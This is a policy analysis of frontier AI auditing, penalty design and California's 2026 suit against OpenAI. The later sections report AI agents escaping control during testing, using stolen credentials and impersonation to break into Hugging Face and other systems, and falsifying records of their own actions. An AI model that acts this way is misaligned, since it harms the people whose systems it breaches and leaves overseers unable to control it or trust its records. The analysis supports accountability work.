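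Stationing evaluators permanently inside a company addresses the delay in yearly audits. An evaluator who sits with the safety team can see a test before anyone has written it up, and can ask why the team dropped another one. But evaluators on site can still miss problems. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades, and the federal examiners who worked permanently in its offices had not caught the risks in time. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to share its view of what is normal, so the state would probably have to rotate them.

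The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. The evaluators examine the model's abilities and safeguards, so their work is closer to part of an adequacy assessment than to an audit of the company's conduct.

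Under the code's two main exceptions, a developer can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Some companies have gone further than the law required. *Third-party compliance reviews* notes that by 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

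### How much an audit can establish

A report can be called an "audit" whether the auditor read a slide deck or spent months with the company's engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a report deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | State of practice in January 2026 |
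|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current audits; the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | The recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditor has not tested | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
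| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The access an auditor needs grows with the level. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Records of computing power can help an auditor discover models the company chose not to present. If they show 30 percent of the company's chips running a project that nobody has mentioned, the auditor knows to ask about it.

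Most outside assessments in early 2026 fell short of AAL-1, which describes the best current work. They relied on public information and products that anyone could use. When developers did share more, they usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor published.

An auditor at the highest assurance level would have to rule out deception by the company. The July attack on Hugging Face added a difficulty, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions. An honest company could unknowingly hand an auditor logs that its own model had altered. Higher assurance will need records that neither staff nor models can change, such as copies that a separate system stores as events happen.

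The paper also recommends that audit findings expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, for example that the developer has not given the model new tools, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would be reviewed periodically, and a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor things that change daily. The Illinois audit includes only the periodic reviews. The federal bill comes closer because its licensed verifiers would produce both six-monthly and supplemental reports.

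The paper has dozens of authors, many of whom work for organizations that test AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical obstacles well, but they also have an interest in laws that create demand for their work. The paper is more credible on this point because it proposes that auditors answer to an outside body, which would restrict those same organizations.

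### Evidence from Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing that arrangement would make the reports more honest.

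The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and randomly placed 233 under a new one, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant no longer controlled their income.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the same pollutants again, soon after the auditor's visit.
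- In the second year, auditors also earned more if the repeat measurements confirmed their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made them up to show compliance.

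Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. Their skills and instruments were the same at both, which is strong evidence that the incentives mattered. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

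The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. A legislature that copied only random assignment might see an effect much smaller than 80 percent.

### What financial auditing learned from Enron

American companies that sell shares to the public have needed outside auditors since the 1930s, and they choose and pay those auditors themselves. Supporters of this arrangement argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. Transparency Coalition makes the same argument for AI auditors, noting that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron.

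The Enron case is at least as good an argument against relying on reputation. Andersen had one of the best reputations in auditing, and it still approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both fees. Andersen collapsed after Enron's shareholders and employees had lost their money, and an AI auditor's collapse after a catastrophe would be even less comfort to the people harmed.

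Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, and made the lead partner step aside after five years. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but independent board members now make the hiring decision instead of managers. The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

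Inspectors have continued to find many poor audits. In about 46 percent of the audits that PCAOB staff examined in their 2023 reviews, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick some risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were false. Still, oversight of client-paid auditors seems to find problems more reliably than it prevents them.

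Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so companies can't shop around for lenient terms, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

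By this standard, the Illinois act is closer to the rules before Enron than to those after it. Its ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning a developer's shares. But an auditor could apparently earn $1 million from the yearly audit and $10 million from advising the same developer on its safeguards, because ordinary fees are not usually a financial interest in a company. The auditor would have to disclose this conflict in its report, and readers might discount the findings, but the developer would still have met its legal duty.

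### How far the lessons carry over

AI auditors have the same basic problem as the auditors in Gujarat, since a company that dislikes their findings can hire someone else next year. METR admitted that worry about future invitations affected some judgment calls in its report on the July attack, which hints at this pressure. It published serious criticism anyway, so dependence does not always silence an evaluator. But METR may have been candid partly because it is a nonprofit that does not rely on audit fees.

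The re-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. A technician can return to a chimney the next day with a similar instrument and compare both readings against a legal limit. Part of a compliance audit can be repeated in the same way, because a second auditor can look at the same logs and confirm whether the developer ran a test on the date it reported. An adequacy assessment has no comparable measurement, since two honest experts could disagree about whether a 90 percent threshold is too high. Random re-checks would therefore work best for compliance audits, but the federal bill provides for repeat assessments only of very large developers, to validate the work of licensed verifiers.

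Random re-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor that has few clients. If officials re-check one in five audits, an auditor that slants its reports on 20 clients has a 99 percent chance of at least one re-check, but an auditor that does so for two clients has only a 36 percent chance. Frontier AI auditors will have few clients, so officials would need to repeat half or more of the audits to deter them as effectively. That is affordable when there are perhaps ten audits a year, though each repeat audit would put a second team inside the company.

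Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that polluted heavily, so accurate reports had consequences. An honest audit report that an AI developer broke a safety promise will change little if the attorney general sees only a redacted version and never acts on it.

### Auditors, secrets and costs

Few auditors are qualified to do this work. The Illinois act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for frontier AI. According to Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST, the federal standards agency, which is now updating it. Unless something better exists by 2028, auditors will have to decide what a competent audit includes and defend that choice.

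Compliance audits need far fewer frontier safety specialists than adequacy assessments do. These specialists are scarce, and they are the people AI companies most want to hire. Illinois lets a firm qualify if it has experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could use its own staff to test records and controls and hire a few specialists to interpret the technical parts. Mowshowitz notes that AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, which could cover more developers, although only those above the spending threshold would get embedded evaluators.

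Developers object, with some reason, that every outsider with access could leak secrets. A thief who stole a frontier model's weights would have a working copy without paying for its training. An auditor who serves three rivals could also unintentionally carry a training method from one to another. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors and security testers handle sensitive material under strict contracts. A developer can also limit access to its most sensitive files to a few members of the audit team, who view them on its premises. The paper also suggests having AI systems analyze or summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust those systems.

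Auditors can answer most audit questions without access to the model weights. For example, they can confirm that a developer restricted access to the weights by examining the access logs and trying to get in without permission. But strict security rules can undermine an audit. If a developer forbids note-taking, the auditor has no evidence to use in answering a complaint, and nobody can re-check the work. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor take full notes and store them at the developer's office in a locked system that only the auditor and officials could open.

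There are no reliable figures yet for the cost of a full audit, but rough estimates suggest it would matter more for smaller developers. A yearly compliance audit that takes ten people four months, at $50,000 per person per month, would cost $2 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold in Illinois. Eight embedded evaluators would cost $4.8 million a year at $600,000 each in salary and overhead, which might compete with industry pay. That is almost 5 percent of the research budget of a developer at AB 1's $100 million limit, and 0.05 percent for one that spends $10 billion. The state could send smaller teams to smaller developers. Developers would also bear the cost of their engineers' time spent answering questions and of any delay to a release, which could easily cost a leading company more than the auditors do.

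### Letting the government assign the auditor

Representative Trahan has proposed that the government assign the outside assessor. The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the developer, which "shall retain" a licensed verifier. Government assignment would remove the incentive that corrupted the reports in Gujarat, because verifiers could no longer win clients by being lenient.

Changing who picks the verifier would not be enough if the developer still negotiated the fee, because it could punish a strict verifier by paying late or disputing the hours. The July text lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees only to cover the cost of a registration scheme, so Congress would have to add a power to collect money for assessments and pay the verifiers from it. One model is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, charges them fees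 and pays its own examiners.

Assigning verifiers to developers removes most of the competition that supporters of private verifiers value, because a better method would no longer attract clients. The government could partly restore that competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up when another team repeats their work. Random assignment also requires more than one eligible verifier. If three exist, but a developer's former employees run one and another has advised the developer on security, only one is left.

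Officials could also misuse the power to assign verifiers. An administration could send a company it disliked the harshest verifier every year, or send a favored company the weakest. A public lottery among qualified verifiers would prevent most of this, as would a rule letting a developer reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest. AB 1 will have to address the same risk, since California would choose the evaluators itself.

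For compliance audits, I think the evidence favors assigning auditors and paying them centrally, because the Gujarat results apply most directly there and the loss of competition matters least. The case is weaker for adequacy assessments, because auditors' lack of skill may be a bigger problem than their lack of independence.

### What would settle the dispute

There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment, which involved hundreds of companies, but officials could test the auditors instead. With a developer's cooperation, they could plant 20 departures from its framework in a set of records, such as a missing test or a release form signed a week late, and give the same set to several audit teams. Some teams would expect the developer to decide whether to hire them again, and others would work for the state at a fixed fee.

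If teams that depend on the developer reported 18 of the 20 departures and the state's teams reported 19, the choice of auditor would hardly matter and legislators could leave it to the companies. If the figures were 9 and 18, the case for assigning auditors would be strong. If both reported only 9, the auditors would need better training or more access, and changing who pays them would help little. The teams' private notes would help distinguish the last two explanations by showing which departures a team had noticed but left out.

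To help settle the dispute over whether compliance audits are enough, a separate group could assess the safeguards of companies that pass the first Illinois audits in 2028. If most of those companies also had adequate safeguards, the cheaper compliance audit would be a good guide to safety. If several had passed with thresholds like the 90 percent in the virology example, Illinois would have reason to add an adequacy assessment. The test would work only if the second group could see the full audit reports, which even state officials cannot currently demand.

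## Penalties: per violation, per day, or a share of compute or turnover

Audits and incident reports change how a developer behaves only if breaking the law has consequences. Lawmakers have set penalties as a fixed sum per violation, a fixed sum per day, or a percentage of a figure that grows with the company, such as turnover (yearly revenue). For the largest developers, the maximum penalty under one law can be more than a thousand times the maximum under another for the same conduct.

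### How each law sets the maximum

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30 percent. The bill based that cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. If a company trained a model on its own chips for $600 million, but renting the same computing power would have cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million. Salaries, data and the cost of serving customers would not have counted.

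The August 2024 amendments allowed these penalties only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no minimum amount of damage, so a small loss could have led to a penalty. In other cases the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. The bill also let the attorney general recover legal costs and damages, including punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers, and courts could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid paying.

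Penalties for auditors and operators of computing clusters were much smaller, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

SB 53 replaced the percentage with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York moved toward the same figure with a 2026 amendment that cut both of its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York can also charge a developer $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees, for operating a frontier model without a current ownership statement on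 file.

Illinois based SB 315 on California's SB 53. If its maximum penalty is on the same scale, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as SB 53's. AB 1 would amend SB 53, so the $1 million cap would also apply to the duties AB 1 adds unless lawmakers raise the cap.

The U.S. House text of the federal FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on frameworks, audits, transparency reports or incident reports, and each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. These fines would apply to every frontier developer, while SB 53 fines only large ones. A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day.

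The same $1 million daily maximum applies when a very large developer breaches its duties toward its licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a request to restrict or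 withdraw a model.

### A 60-day breach under each law

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in yearly turnover and has trained a new model using computing power worth $1 billion at cloud prices. In its framework, the developer promises outside testing before every release, but it releases this model untested and completes the tests 60 days later. Assume this breaks every law below and counts as a single continuing violation.

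| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | One violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 13 or 39 minutes |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | One violation | $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation | About 2 or 7 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | 60 days at $1 million | $60 million | 13 hours |
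| SB 1047 | 10 or 30 percent of $1 billion | $100 million, or $300 million for a later violation, but nothing without harm or an imminent threat | 22 or 66 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

If the company kept the model running for 60 days after the Secretary of Commerce ordered it withdrawn, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act would be $600 million. The Secretary would have to issue a final order during that time, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days.

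These figures are legal maximums, and a court or the Commission could impose far less. The totals also depend on how officials count violations. If the company broke five promises for each of three models, prosecutors could argue that it committed 15 violations. SB 53's maximum would then be $15 million, and the FRONTIER Act's would be $900 million over 60 days.

It can also be hard to decide whether a violation "continues". An incident report that arrives 60 days late is plainly late on each of those days. But a developer that skipped a test before a release could argue that it broke its promise once, on the release date, and owes at most $1 million under the federal bill. The government would reply that the breach lasted as long as customers were using the untested model. The bill does not settle this, and if customers used the model for 60 days, the government's reading would make the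 maximum penalty 60 times higher.

A flat sum is also a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory with $10 million in yearly revenue and a model that cost $200 million in computing power could face a $60 million penalty for filing an incident report 60 days late. That is six years of its revenue, and the same penalty the company with $40 billion in turnover could face. SB 53 would allow no fine, because the laboratory is not a large developer. The EU's maximum would be €15 million. SB 1047's would be $20 million if the violation caused harm, because it based the penalty on how much the company had spent on the model.

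### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that rational offenders weigh what they gain from an offense against the punishment they can expect. By this reasoning, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities detect the breach and win their case, F is the penalty, and G is the company's gain from the breach.

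Suppose the outside tests would have delayed the release by ten days, and the new model brings in $5 million of extra profit a day. The company gains $50 million by skipping the tests. It breaks even on average if its chance of being caught equals that gain divided by the penalty. That chance is about 4 percent under the EU's maximum penalty of $1.2 billion and 83 percent under the FRONTIER Act's $60 million. Under SB 53, the company would be $49 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the $1 million penalty.

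SB 1047 allowed its $100 million penalty for a first violation only after harm or an imminent threat. A penalty of that size would seem to need a 50 percent chance of being imposed to deter this kind of breach. If 1 in 100 releases like this one led to harm or an imminent threat, the expected penalty could not exceed $1 million, even if the state won every case. The amendment therefore reduced the expected penalty for this kind of breach to the level of SB 53's. A developer would still have had to consider the damages it might owe after a disaster, and the attorney general could have argued that releasing such a model untested was itself an imminent threat.

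These results depend heavily on the fines officials actually impose. If the Commission usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the EU's figure would rise from about 4 percent to 42 percent. The gain is also uncertain, and could be far more than $50 million for a company racing a rival to a major release.

Daily penalties give a company already in breach a reason to stop. Under SB 53, a second day of breach raises the maximum penalty only if the attorney general can count it as a new violation. But a daily penalty works only if it exceeds the company's daily gain from the breach. If adding a required safeguard would reduce a model's profit by $5 million a day, a company fined $1 million a day for omitting it would still be $4 million a day better off, however long the breach lasted.

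A fine based on a percentage of turnover avoids this problem for the largest companies, but its size has little to do with how dangerous the conduct was. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud storage could face a larger fine than a specialist AI developer for the same breach. Under the EU Act, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and keep the fine proportionate, which leaves much of the decision about the amount to its judgment.

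### Reputation, court orders and the risk of silence

Supporters of modest fines can argue that a company that breaks the law could also lose customers. If a court found that a developer had lied about safety, hospitals, banks and government buyers could stop using its products. If the company in the example expected to lose $500 million in profit this way, its total loss under SB 53 would be $501 million including the fine, and a 10 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

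That argument depends on customers learning of the breach and caring about it. They may care about a leak of their own data but much less about a skipped test for biological weapons risk, since most of the possible victims are strangers. Reputation probably deters least when the public cannot easily judge how serious a broken promise was.

An injunction can cost a developer more than a fine. If a judge orders the company to withdraw the model for 30 days, the company loses $150 million of extra profit, however low the statutory penalty is. SB 1047 would have allowed injunctions before anyone was hurt, and the FRONTIER Act allows them for violations of its reporting and framework rules. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for civil penalties, so a California prosecutor who wants an injunction apparently has to use another law.

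Large fines can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken its framework and faces a $60 million penalty. It will certainly pay if it tells the authorities, but if it keeps quiet it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is $12 million. The law would have to add a penalty of more than $240 million for concealment to make silence cost more than disclosure. This extra penalty has to rise with the original fine.

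A discount for companies that report themselves solves the problem more cheaply. If the developer paid only 10 percent of the fine after reporting itself, disclosure would cost $6 million, while silence would still have an expected cost of $12 million. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration similarly waives penalties, in general, for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, which gives investigators information about errors that caused no accident. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clause sets only a maximum, so a court could be lenient with a company that reported itself, but the clause guarantees no discount.

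Another drawback of high penalties is that they give companies a reason to promise less when the law holds them to their own promises. Raising SB 53's cap to $100 million without adding minimum requirements could therefore produce vaguer frameworks. The federal bill is less vulnerable to this problem because it sets minimum requirements for frameworks.

### Who may sue

Public officials enforce all of these laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and in Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315. New York's attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, while the state's supervising office imposes, after a hearing, the daily penalty for missing ownership statements. The European Commission imposes the EU's fines itself, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

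The FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general sue, along with any state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports. A state must normally notify the federal government before filing. If the federal government sues first, no state can sue the same developer over the same violation while that case continues. If a state sues first, a later federal case puts the state's case on hold.

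More enforcers should make it more likely that someone acts on a breach, but these rules let the federal government take over a case. An administration friendly to a developer could sue, settle for a small sum and have a court approve the settlement as a final judgment. The state's case would then probably be over, because the hold on it lifts only if the court dismisses the federal claim without a binding decision on its merits.

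The RAISE Act expressly gives members of the public no right to sue under it, and SB 53 gives them no right to collect its penalties. One reason to exclude them is that a developer that breaks a promise about testing often injures nobody in particular. Private suits could also require juries in many courts to interpret the same technical document. But private lawyers can bring cases that an attorney general lacks the staff or political will to pursue.

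California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts have let private plaintiffs use it to challenge violations of statutes that give them no right to sue. Someone who lost money because a developer broke SB 53 might therefore be able to use it to seek repayment or an injunction, though not the civil penalty. No court is known to have decided this.

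People who are injured can also sue under ordinary law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman personally of selling a defective product, failing to warn about it, negligence and unfair competition. The plaintiff filed in San Francisco and asked for a jury trial.

### Employees who report violations

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. Protecting those who speak up makes detection more likely, but how much this deters companies depends on the size of the fine. If a good reporting channel raised the probability of detection in the example from 2 to 10 percent, the expected EU penalty would rise from $24 million to $120 million, enough to outweigh the $50 million gain. The expected penalty under SB 53 would rise from $20,000 to $100,000, which would make no practical difference.

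SB 1047 had the broadest whistleblower protection. Under the final text from the California Legislature, a developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The protection also covered warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was below the compute limit. Every quarter, developers had to share internal complaints with officers and directors whom the complaints did not implicate.

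SB 53 kept the anonymous internal channel but protects a smaller group, employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw a falsified test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A employee covered by SB 53 who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

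The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, as Morrison Foerster notes, though New York's general labor law protects workers who report a serious danger to public safety. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. That would help employees whose identity stayed secret, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no protection for those whose employers found out.

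None of the three state laws offers whistleblowers a financial reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar reward would have little effect under SB 53, because 30 percent of the largest fine for one violation is $300,000 and an employee might be giving up a career worth much more.

### California's suit against OpenAI

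No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The main enforcement action so far, over the attack on Hugging Face, relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's law on public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares), but not under SB 53.

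The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards during experiments, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also describes similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

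*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, breaks the unfair competition claim into three parts. The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, acted unfairly by developing powerful models without matching safeguards, and committed fraud. The fraud claim covers both OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials to enter other systems. If the court accepts the part about the agents, a company could be responsible for deception by its agents that no employee ordered or knew about.

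The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is 1/400 of SB 53's cap, but the total depends on how many violations the court counts. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack committed one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $3.5 million together. If the court counted each time a misleading statement reached a Californian, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

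The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, had asked how often frontier models went rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. OpenAI has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

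Even so, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The case may also affect what other developers disclose. The state sued OpenAI after it published technical reports about the attack and invited METR to investigate, which may discourage rivals from doing the same. However, if the court finds that OpenAI hid dozens of other incidents, rivals may conclude that partial disclosure is riskier than full disclosure.

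Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, which seems plausible. The state would have had to prove a violation, such as inadequate protection against misuse of the model, and that the violation caused theft or damage to property. The agents used stolen credentials, and Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation.

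Other states are also using general laws against OpenAI. According to Boone, at least eight were already suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, also names Altman and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer law (PPC Land, 2026). These cases concern a product the public used, so they are closer to ordinary consumer litigation than California's case about experiments inside a company.

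Public nuisance suits can lead to large payments, but they can take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and other California cities and counties joined it. A trial court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the hazard, but an appeals court narrowed the order. The case ended in 2019 with a settlement of $305 million. OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The state will have to show that the danger continues, so the other losses of control are very important to its case.
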